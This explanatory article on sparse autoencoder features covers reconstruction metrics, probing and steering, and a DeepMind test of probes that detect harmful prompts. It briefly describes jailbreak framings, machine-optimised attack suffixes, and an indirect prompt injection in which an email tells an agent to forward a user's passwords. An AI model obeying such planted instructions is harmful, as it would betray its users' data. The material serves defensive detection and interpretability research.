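# Testing interpretability features on real tasks, from unsafe query detection to refusal

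## Sparse autoencoder features and what counts as a downstream task

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can name. Since 2023, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have used SAEs to look for parts that correspond to ideas such as Arabic text, a famous bridge or a request for something dangerous. If SAEs find such parts, they should have practical uses. A company could flag dangerous requests by monitoring one part, or make a chatbot refuse fewer harmless questions by turning down another. Experiments are needed to show whether these uses work, and much of the argument about SAEs since 2025 has been about which experiments count.

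### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 entries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that some neurons, the individual units of the network, seem to respond only to Python code, but many others respond to unrelated scraps of text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more things than an activation has numbers, so each thing has a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap.

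An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a much longer list z, with m numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c, while σ is a fixed kind of function that turns most entries into zeros. The columns of D are directions d₁, d₂, … in activation space, so the rebuilt activation is the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus the constant c. A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one entry of z together with its direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features each and a target of between 80 and 320 active on any one token.

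Training minimises a loss over a large stock of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on feature activity, and λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for a sparser z. Training uses no human labels, so any meaning the features have is a by-product of reconstructing activations from only a few of them.

The main variants differ in σ and S. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks features that should be strongly active. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one on GPT-4 with 16 million features. A JumpReLU SAE, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature its own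 learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features (the L0 penalty).

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a characteristic, stated in words, that a text has or lacks, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence of a single concept. A second language model usually names a feature by comparing texts where its value is high with texts where it is low and proposing what distinguishes them. The name is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by having a model mark new texts for the proposed concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. For example, a feature labeled "harmful request" may fail to activate on half of all harmful requests and may also activate on crime novels.

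### Four prompts scored by hand

In this invented example, an SAE has three features, and someone wants to detect harmful intent, meaning that a request seeks or enables harm. The numbers are the features' values on four prompts.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Violence | How-to request | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to build a bomb. | yes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Tell me how to force my neighbour's door. | yes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
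| Which museum shows medieval swords? | no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| How do I bake bread? | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. A dense probe multiplies each of the 2,304 numbers in the full activation by its own weight and adds up the results, without using the SAE. A k-sparse probe may use only k inputs. Gurnee and colleagues defined k-sparse probes for neurons, and later work applied them to SAE features. A 1-sparse SAE probe therefore uses a single column of the table.

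*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) selects the k features whose average value differs most between the two classes, then fits a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on them. In the table, "violence" and "how-to request" each average 2 on the harmful prompts and 1 on the harmless ones, while "question mark" averages 0 on the harmful prompts and 2 on the harmless ones. With k = 1, the rule therefore picks "question mark" and gives it a negative weight, so a prompt without a question mark counts as harmful.

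The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table has two harmful and two harmless prompts, which makes four harmful-harmless pairs. On "violence" alone, the bomb prompt ranks above both swords and bread, while the door prompt ranks above bread but not swords, so the AUROC is 3/4. On "how-to request", both harmful prompts rank above swords and tie with bread. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is also 3/4. The question mark, with its sign reversed, ranks all four pairs correctly and scores 1. A 2-sparse probe that adds "violence" to "how-to request" also scores 1, because the harmful prompts total 5 and 3 while the harmless prompts total 2 each.

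Two probes now have perfect scores, but one of them only detects punctuation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses examples from a different source or in a different style, would reveal this, while more prompts of the same style would not. Suppose we turn the commands into questions and the questions into commands ("How do I build a bomb?", "Tell me how to bake bread."). Only the last column changes, because the harmful prompts now have the question marks. The AUROC of the punctuation probe falls from 1 to 0, while the sum of the other two features still scores 1.

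In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly sorted what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern. Noise holds only in the training examples, and with more data the probe stops learning it. A spurious correlation, such as the question mark, holds throughout the original data source but fails elsewhere. The true signal holds both in that source and elsewhere. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) test set used datasets and jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) that were not used in training.

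The example also explains the appeal of SAE probes. A person can find a feature labelled "question mark" in a sparse probe and remove it, whereas the weights of a dense probe have no labels. Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to transfer better even without this editing, which is a separate claim, and their experiment gave evidence against it.

A sparse code can also lose the information a probe needs to predict the label. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a post from a research training programme in autumn 2023, found that classifiers on SAE features did consistently worse than classifiers on raw activations at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A commenter who reran the code found that one of the SAEs had the same two features active on every example and no others, so its classifier had only two numbers to use. The SAE had learned those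 features to reconstruct activations on general text, and film reviews are not typical of general text.

Steering uses a feature's direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation x with x + αdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of the chosen feature and α sets the strength. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made a chatbot mention the bridge in its answers. The table can't be used to predict the effect of adding the "violence" direction while the model reads the bread prompt. The model might refuse or write a gory recipe, depending on how later layers use the direction, which a detection score doesn't measure.

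### No list of true features

A more direct way to judge an SAE would be to compare its features with the ones the model uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a real language model, which is the reason both Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues give for turning to practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues instead built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose, so they knew which features an SAE should find. In the more realistic version of that test, three of four SAE types each recovered fewer than one direction in ten. This shows that SAEs can miss features that are present, but not how many they miss in an actual model.

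*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the most developed attempt to evaluate features without a list of the correct ones. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few "atoms" from one fixed dictionary, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They also prove that, with suitable sparsity, larger and larger SAEs should recover the most common atoms first and keep them, which can be checked. On two text embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

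These figures are evidence against the suspicion that SAE dictionaries are arbitrary, which arose because two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. But the figures don't provide a ground truth for the features. All the SAEs share one training objective, so features that recur across them could still differ from the units the model computes with.

Researchers disagree even about which unit to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws on studies of image and language models to argue that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that the network's own neurons are its interpretable parts. On that view, an SAE has little superposition to undo.

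Without ground truth to check against, researchers relied on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for usefulness, and mainly on reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by the same team, reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving such scores but could not use the lower error to learn what SAEs can do. The team now wants even the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to be judged by how much they help on tasks. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. For years its main aim was to decompose models completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a shift towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

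### What makes a task downstream

Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one "that can be described without making any reference to interpretability". Flagging harmful requests meets this definition, because one can explain the inputs, the correct answers and the consequences of mistakes to a person who has never heard of an SAE. Finding a sparse code with low error does not meet it. The definition is useful in practice because it allows SAEs to be compared with other methods. A keyword filter, a dense probe or a second language model with a good prompt can also try to flag harmful requests, and an SAE has to match these baselines.

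The team also required that its own task have an objective measure of success, an outcome other people cared about, and a plausible advantage for SAEs. The last condition makes the SAE's loss on the task more informative, but one loss is not conclusive. Smith and colleagues concede that a task can suit SAEs badly for reasons nobody foresaw.

Gao and colleagues report a "downstream loss", and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, report a similar measure for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both groups replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction partway through a run and measure how much worse the model then predicts the next token. "Downstream" here means later in the network. This measure is more informative than raw reconstruction error because it gives weight to the errors that affect the model's output,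 but it fails the DeepMind test because nobody outside interpretability has a use for a model with a reconstruction spliced into it.

The other case is probing for facts that nobody needs to detect. Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 properties, including verb tense, to learn how models store them. Gao and colleagues used 61 classification datasets to check whether the SAE had learned features they expected, such as sentiment. The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues include whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball. These tasks technically meet the definition because they can be described without mentioning interpretability, but nobody needs the answers, and a search engine could tell you which sport the athlete plays. The collections are therefore weaker evidence that anybody should deploy an SAE. They are still good evidence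 about how probes behave when examples are few or labels are wrong, and results from 113 datasets are less likely to reflect a lucky choice of dataset than results from one.

Understanding a model can itself be a downstream task if success has an outside check. Google DeepMind gives the example of an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. A contestant could win by talking to the model and never opening it up. (Google DeepMind calls exercises of this kind "proxy tasks", because they stand in for a larger aim. They are tasks, unlike the proxy metrics above.)

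### Detecting, changing and discovering

People want features for three jobs: detecting a known concept, such as harmful intent in a prompt; steering a model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse less often; and discovering something that nobody specified in advance, such as a fault in a dataset or an unwanted behaviour in a model. Peng and colleagues, in their 2025 position paper, separate these jobs by the role of the concept, which is an input to detection and steering but the output of discovery. The concept that is discovered need not be new to the researcher, who may know what surprise is but not that it is what makes readers click on a headline.

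A feature can work for detection but not for steering, or the reverse. Detection requires the feature to be active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise, while steering requires later layers to respond to the feature's direction. He and colleagues looked for refusal features by recording which ones were active while a model declined a request for help with hacking. They wanted to make the model refuse every request, including harmless ones. A feature that does this well triggers refusal, but that doesn't show whether it can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

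Detection and discovery differ mostly in what an SAE has to compete with. In detection, anyone with labelled examples can train a dense probe. The SAE starts at a disadvantage against that probe because its encoder computes features from the activation and cannot add information that the activation lacks. In discovery, an investigator who does not yet know what to look for has no labels to train a probe with, but can search a list of named features. Discovery also tolerates errors better. A misleading feature wastes some of the investigator's time, and the investigator can confirm a correct lead by other means, whereas a deployed detector repeats its mistakes on every prompt.

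Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested one kind of unit on all three tasks. They used neurons from open-weight models rather than SAE features, so the results do not transfer directly. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The detection results alone would therefore understate how useful neurons are.

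Google DeepMind similarly concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for finding the unexpected but a poor substitute for a purpose-built dataset once the target is clear. The right baseline also depends on the task. An SAE-based detector should be compared with a dense probe trained on the same labels, and feature steering should be compared with a plain instruction in the prompt. Discovery needs a baseline too, since Kantamneni and colleagues found some of the same dataset faults without an SAE, including by reading the texts on which a dense probe scored highest.

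## Why good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features

Groups that release SAEs usually publish reconstruction scores with them, because computing these scores requires no labels or specific task. Someone who wants to flag harmful requests can't conclude from 99% explained variance that an SAE's features capture whatever the model represents about harm. That conclusion requires several further assumptions, and experiments have found cases where each of them is false.

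### Error, variance, sparsity and loss

The squared error of a reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖², depends on the scale of the activations, which differs greatly between models, so researchers often report the fraction of variance explained (FVE) instead:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The sums run over tokens, and x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1, while one that always outputs the average scores 0. Reconstruction scores are hard to interpret without L0, the average number of features active on a token, because more active features normally allow a closer reconstruction.

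Replacing x with x̂ in the model shows how much the reconstruction errors worsen its next-token predictions. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on one token, the loss on that token rises by about 0.105.

Replacing the layer's output with an uninformative constant raises the loss much more than using the SAE does, and many papers report "loss recovered", the share of that larger rise that the SAE avoids. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation as the constant, while *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) uses zeros. Both replacements are so harmful that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. When Yin and colleagues improved an SAE on GPT-2 small, the rise in loss fell by nearly 30%, from 0.142 to 0.101, but loss recovered only moved from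 98.6% to 99.0%.

FVE and the loss after splicing can lead to different conclusions about the same SAEs. He and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on FVE but generally reduced the loss after splicing. FVE also stayed substantial in nearly every layer, whereas the spliced model's performance dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4 and gradually improved in later layers.

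On Qwen3-4B, the two measures rank SAEs differently. A transformer layer has two main parts, attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the middle layers, SAEs on MLP outputs had notably lower FVE than SAEs on attention outputs, yet they preserved the model's predictions better. Part of this difference may come from how much the model depends on each output rather than from the quality of the SAEs. *ReSAE* (2026) avoids that complication by comparing two ways of training SAEs on the same model. The SAEs that explained less of the raw variance preserved more of the model's next-token performance.

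Reconstruction errors of the same size can evidently affect a model's output by different amounts. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities much more than moving to a random point at the same distance. The gap is generally smaller when the random points resemble real activations, which suggests that part of the original gap came from using unrealistic random points.

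### What the inference needs

To get from "this SAE has low error" to "its features will detect harmful intent", one needs three premises:

1. The model's activations contain the signal, so that a dense probe on them could find it.
2. If the average error is small, the reconstruction keeps that signal.
3. A signal that survives in the reconstruction sits in one feature or a few, which a person can find and name.

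Steering needs a further premise, that changing those features changes the behaviour in the intended way.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision network computes for whole images, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from two trained networks, BiomedParse, which is made for medical images, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. As a control, they also used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, whose activations were a poor source of features. They tried 32 SAE configurations for each network and tested the features on recognising anatomy.

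An SAE can compress the output of an untrained network fairly well, because compression only requires some statistical regularity. SAEs on the random network explained 59% to 92% of the variance, which overlaps with the 89% to 94% for the trained BiomedParse. But the features from the random network reached an AUROC of only 0.606 to 0.651 on the anatomy tasks. Dense classifiers scored 0.907 on the trained BiomedParse and 0.912 on DINOv3, and the best SAEs recovered 90% and 93% of those scores.

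The control doesn't show whether the random network's embeddings lacked the anatomical information or the SAE lost it. Telling these apart would require a dense score for that network. Among the trained networks, SAEs on DINOv3 explained less variance (65% to 84%) than SAEs on BiomedParse, yet their features classified better. This experiment used images, and random-feature baselines for language-model benchmarks raise separate questions about those benchmarks.

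### Small errors in the wrong place

An SAE can have a small average error and still lose the signal a task needs, most simply when that signal has low variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One encodes the topic and takes the values +10 and −10 equally often, and the other encodes harmful intent and takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. Their variances are 100 and 1. An SAE that keeps only the topic explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but nobody can detect harmful intent from its output. An SAE that keeps only harmful intent explains about 1% of the variance and allows perfect detection.

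Real activations can be far more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values make nearly all the variance lie along one direction, the first principal component. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fractions then combine as follows:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

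SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside that direction makes up only about 1/890 of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of this remainder unexplained but still scored 99.96% overall.

This is an extreme case, and preprocessing matters a lot. For Google's original Gemma Scope SAEs and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was only a few percent larger than the reported error. For Alibaba's Qwen Scope SAEs, it was about 99 times larger until Delisle and Tan filtered out the most extreme activations, as had been done in training.

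Sparsity also affects which signals disappear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a kind of processing leaves a steady trace along one direction and a varied pattern across many others. Suppose the trace has size 0.5, and the pattern is spread over 100 directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each. An SAE whose features match these directions and activate only above 0.4 will keep the trace and drop nearly all of the pattern, although the pattern has four times the squared length. If these directions together carry 1% of the activation's variance, the SAE can lose the whole pattern and still explain 99% of the variance. The remaining trace is a simple correlate of the processing, and someone using a probe might mistake it for the processing itself.

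*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, the tokens that small SAEs reconstruct poorly are largely the same ones that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly. Enlarging the dictionary may therefore still leave those tokens poorly reconstructed.

### Equal error, different readouts

The two SAEs in the topic example have very different errors. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that SAEs are not interchangeable even when they have the same error and the same sparsity. The argument concerns "readouts", the predictions of linear probes refitted after the reconstruction.

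The probes use ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor but penalises large weights. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X and their labels in a list y. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

The resulting predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The ridge prediction operator, K_X, is a matrix that maps any labelling of the n examples to the predictions of the best penalised probe for that labelling. It depends only on the activations, so comparing it with the same operator for the reconstruction covers every possible labelling at once. Deshpande defines the distortion for a labelling as the squared distance between the two operators' predictions.

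The counterexample uses only two examples and two coordinates. The original activations form the identity matrix, and each reconstruction changes one diagonal entry from 1 to 1.5. The penalty λ is 0.5.

| | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of example 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activation of example 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
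| Active features per example | | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion, label picks out example 1 | | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion, label picks out example 2 | | 0 | 0.037 |

One labelling gives example 1 the value 1 and example 2 the value 0, so only the first weight matters. On the original activations, the probe minimises ½(w − 1)² + ½w², which gives w = 0.5. Its prediction for example 1 is therefore 0.5 rather than 1, because of the penalty. On reconstruction A, the prediction rises to 1.5²/(1.5² + 1) = 0.692. The distortion is the squared difference, 0.192² = 0.037. Reconstruction B does not change example 1, so the prediction stays at 0.5 and the distortion is 0. With the other labelling, the distortion is 0 for A and 0.037 for B.

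"Distortion" here means any change, including a helpful one. Reconstruction A moved the prediction closer to the correct label. If A had shrunk the entry to 0.5 instead, the squared error would still be 0.25, but the prediction would fall to 0.2 and the distortion would be 0.09. The AUROC wouldn't change in either case, because example 1 still ranks above example 2. The example shows that error and sparsity don't determine what a probe can read, but it doesn't show a detector failing.

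Deshpande also proves that squared error puts an upper bound on distortion, and that a perfect reconstruction has no distortion. But the bound can be very loose. In the two-dimensional case, it allows a total distortion of up to 1.56, about forty times the actual value.

A related result compares the loss from dropping a direction under the two measures. For squared error, the loss is σ², the direction's total squared size over the examples. For readouts, counting all labellings equally, it is (σ²/(σ² + nλ))², which levels off at 1. With nλ = 1, dropping a direction with σ² = 100 causes 100 times the loss of dropping one with σ² = 1 under squared error, but only about four times the loss for readouts. Both measures still rank the directions in the same order, so the small ones are dropped first under either measure, at least in this simplified setting, which limits the number of directions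 rather than imposing sparsity. Protecting a particular small direction requires specifying in advance which tasks matter. When Deshpande did this on artificial data, the median distortion on the chosen family of tasks fell by 25% and reconstruction did not visibly worsen.

### Training an SAE to keep readouts

Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with a penalty on distortion, using random labellings rather than any named task. The SAEs had 16,384 features and a target L0 of 32. Deshpande chose the smallest penalty that, in a preliminary sweep on separate data, cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. In three new pairs of SAEs, each pair sharing its starting point and training data, the penalty reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% on held-out activations. Reconstruction error was also very slightly lower.

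The size of the gain partly reflects the selection rule, which targeted about 10%. More importantly, the improvement repeated in all three runs at matched error, so ordinary training loses readable information that an equally accurate SAE could keep. The gain was also uneven, with the new SAEs doing clearly better on 67% to 69% of random labellings and the ordinary ones doing better on 9% to 10%.

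The benefits did not extend to every task. The new SAEs preserved next-token predictions on ordinary text slightly better than the ordinary SAEs did when spliced into GPT-2, but they did worse on indirect object identification. In this standard task from research on model circuits, the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Without an SAE, GPT-2 got 99.7% of these prompts right. Accuracy with the new SAEs was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ones. GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights, so they can't adapt to changed activations as a refitted probe can.

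Sparse concept probes did not improve either. Deshpande tested probes limited to five features on 113 labelled tasks, using one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small open research model. The probes' average AUROC was 0.004 lower with the new SAE. The difference is tiny and comes from a single pair, but it does not suggest that better readouts concentrate concepts in fewer features.

### Lost or spread out

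A failed feature probe can mean that the reconstruction no longer contains the signal, or that the signal is still there but no small set of features holds it. Deshpande's Pythia test separates these cases by scoring probes on the original activation, the full reconstruction, all the SAE's features together, and only five, two or one of them. If the score drops between the original activation and the reconstruction, the SAE has lost information that a linear probe could use. If it drops only when the probe is limited to a few features, the information is spread across more features. For harmful intent, the comparison requires training a dense probe on reconstructions of harmful prompts, as well as the usual one on the original activations.

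A hypothetical SAE shows how large the second effect can be. It reconstructs every activation perfectly and has 20 features for specific crimes, such as arson or card fraud. Each feature is active on a different 5% of harmful prompts and never on harmless ones. A probe with one of these features ranks 5% of harmful prompts above all the harmless ones and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.05 + 0.95/2 = 0.525, barely better than guessing. With five features it reaches 0.625, and with all 20 it reaches 1. The probe needs all 20 because the SAE has no single feature for "harmful", even though it loses no information and each feature may be perfectly interpretable.

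Using more features, or grouping them by hand, can help when information is spread across several features, but no choice of features will recover information the SAE has lost. That requires a different SAE or the original activation.

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained, then measured both reconstruction and probing. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that every direction had equal variance. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. Yin and colleagues replaced the SAE's fixed activation function with a learned one.

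| Change | Effect on reconstruction | Effect on probing |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening, ReLU SAEs (Sarawatula and Klindt) | FVE falls from 0.813 to 0.772 | Accuracy with one feature rises from 0.757 to 0.812 |
| Whitening, TopK SAEs (Sarawatula and Klindt) | FVE falls from 0.837 to 0.794 | Accuracy with one feature rises from 0.754 to 0.809 |
| Removing the dominant direction (Delisle and Tan) | Error outside that direction falls by 0.8% to 33.9% | Average accuracy with 20 features changes by less than one point |
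| Learned activation function (Yin and colleagues) | Squared error on Pythia-160M falls by up to 87% | Accuracy with all features is 93.71%, against 93.69% before |

The whitening result is the strongest evidence, because reconstruction and probing moved in opposite directions for both types of SAE. It also fits the account above, since whitening stops high-variance directions from dominating training. The result from Yin and colleagues is weaker evidence than the size of the error reduction suggests. A probe that uses every feature can add up a signal however widely it is spread, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether individual features improved.

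The loss after splicing is also an unreliable guide to probing performance. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) divides Gemma-2-2B's activations into a "live" and a "quiet" part. Removing the quiet part, without using an SAE, reduced loss recovered to between 92% and 95%. But probes on the live part alone did about as well as probes on the full activation at layer 12, and slightly better at layer 20.

### When lower error comes from worse features

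Low reconstruction error can even result from features that mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs with an L0 of 5 on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. Under this limit, an SAE made from the 50 correct features had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE whose features blended several of the true ones had an error of 2.73. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore favor the trained SAE over the correct one.

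A smaller case shows why mixing features reduces reconstruction error. Suppose feature A is active, feature B is also active 80% of the time, both have size 1, and the SAE may use only one feature to reconstruct them. If the SAE feature represents A alone, the reconstruction misses B whenever B is present, and the average squared error is 0.8. If it represents A plus 0.8 of B, the error is 0.04 when B is present and 0.64 when it is absent, which averages 0.16. Training therefore favours the mixture. The resulting feature looks like a detector for A, but adding its direction to an activation would also push the model towards B.

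Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0 and therefore mix features. Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. They use overlap between feature directions as a warning sign of mixing, and on Gemma-2-2B the L0 from this method coincided with the best sparse-probing results.

Reconstruction scores don't account for two things that affect steering, how features act in combination and which ones the experimenter picks. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of active features and checked whether the combined effect on behaviour equalled the sum of the individual effects. The two were often nearly equal, but across six matched SAEs the size of the discrepancy did not track reconstruction quality.

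Delisle and Tan show that the choice of features matters even within one SAE. They tried to make Pythia-1.4B switch between "is" and "are" by altering five features, chosen from the 50 whose removal most increased the model's loss. This never worked. They then excluded the features that help rebuild the dominant direction, chose five from the next 50 in the ranking, and succeeded in 32% of cases. Both attempts used the same SAE, so the reconstruction error was the same.

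## Detecting unsafe queries

Using a probe to flag dangerous requests before a chatbot answers them takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features work well for this, and other groups have since built detectors from SAE features, attention heads and plain activations. Not all of these groups define "unsafe" the same way, which affects how far their results can be compared.

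### What counts as harmful intent

Smith and colleagues label a prompt harmful if the user asks the model to do something harmful or enable harm. The label depends only on the request, so a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful even if a jailbreak works and the model provides them. The model wrongly refusing a bread recipe doesn't make that request harmful either. A detector trained on the model's refusals would instead learn to treat successful jailbreaks as harmless.

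The definition gives clear answers in some cases where the wording of a prompt is misleading:

| Prompt | Sounds dangerous? | Harmful intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to build a bomb. | yes | yes |
| The same request, wrapped in a role-play story | less so | yes |
| How many words are in this text: "Explain how to build a bomb."? | yes | no |
| A list of instructions that includes the bomb request and tells the model to ignore it | yes | no |
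| How do I kill a process that has frozen? | yes | no |
| A request for a bread recipe, wrapped in the same role-play story | perhaps | no |

The model can answer "six" to the third prompt without helping anyone build anything, because the quoted text is only a request. If the quoted text were working instructions, counting its words would still be harmless, but correcting or completing the instructions would not.

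Other prompts have no clear label. A burglar and a tenant who has lost a key could use the same words to ask how to open a locked door. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of whoever writes the labelling rules. Experimenters usually label a prompt by its source, so every prompt in a collection of harmful requests counts as harmful.

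The definition also assumes that any harmful intent comes from the user. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. The input is dangerous even though the user's request is harmless. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, and some detectors count it as malicious.

### How DeepMind set up its test

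For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Before training, they removed formatting differences between the two sets, some of which they had noticed by inspecting SAE features. The OOD set drew on a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset, and AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

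They then made both classes harder to classify. They added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, using role-play framings and a machine-optimised suffix in training and two other jailbreaks in the OOD set. When attacks differed in strength, they put the weaker ones in training. They also wrapped prompts in instructions that made them innocuous. The training instructions were to count the words or ignore one item in a list, and the OOD instructions were to repeat the prompt in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. This gave 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

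The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which had given the most reliable results. A prompt has many tokens but a probe needs a single list of numbers, so the team compared two ways of producing one. Max pooling takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so a feature that is active on a single word still counts. The other method reads the features only at the marker that closes the user's turn, and it worked about as well. The team suggests the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker. Anthropic researchers had found a larger benefit from max pooling when they looked for misuse of biology, where the evidence may be scattered through the prompt.

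The team chose the features for its k-sparse probes in two ways. The first compared class averages, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. This method considers features one at a time, so it can pick several that carry nearly the same information. The second fitted a regression on all the features with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. The team adjusted the penalty until about k features were left, then refitted the probe on those features without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results, so the later findings are unlikely to be due to poor feature selection.

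### What the probes found

| Probe | Same distribution as training | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC about 0.999 |
| Single SAE feature | Cannot fit even the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best one comes close in some cases |
| k-sparse SAE probe | Near perfect for moderate k | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0018 below the dense probe | 0.048 below, or 0.039 after finetuning the SAE |

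The dense probe detected unsafe queries almost perfectly, even with jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed for detection, and a linear classifier could learn to extract it from about 4,000 examples.

No single feature matched the dense probe. The team tried k-sparse probes with k from 2 to 50 and found that five features closed most of the gap, while about 20 were enough to fit the training set. But the k-sparse probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe when tested on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. Its possible explanations include flaws in the SAEs and the possibility that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

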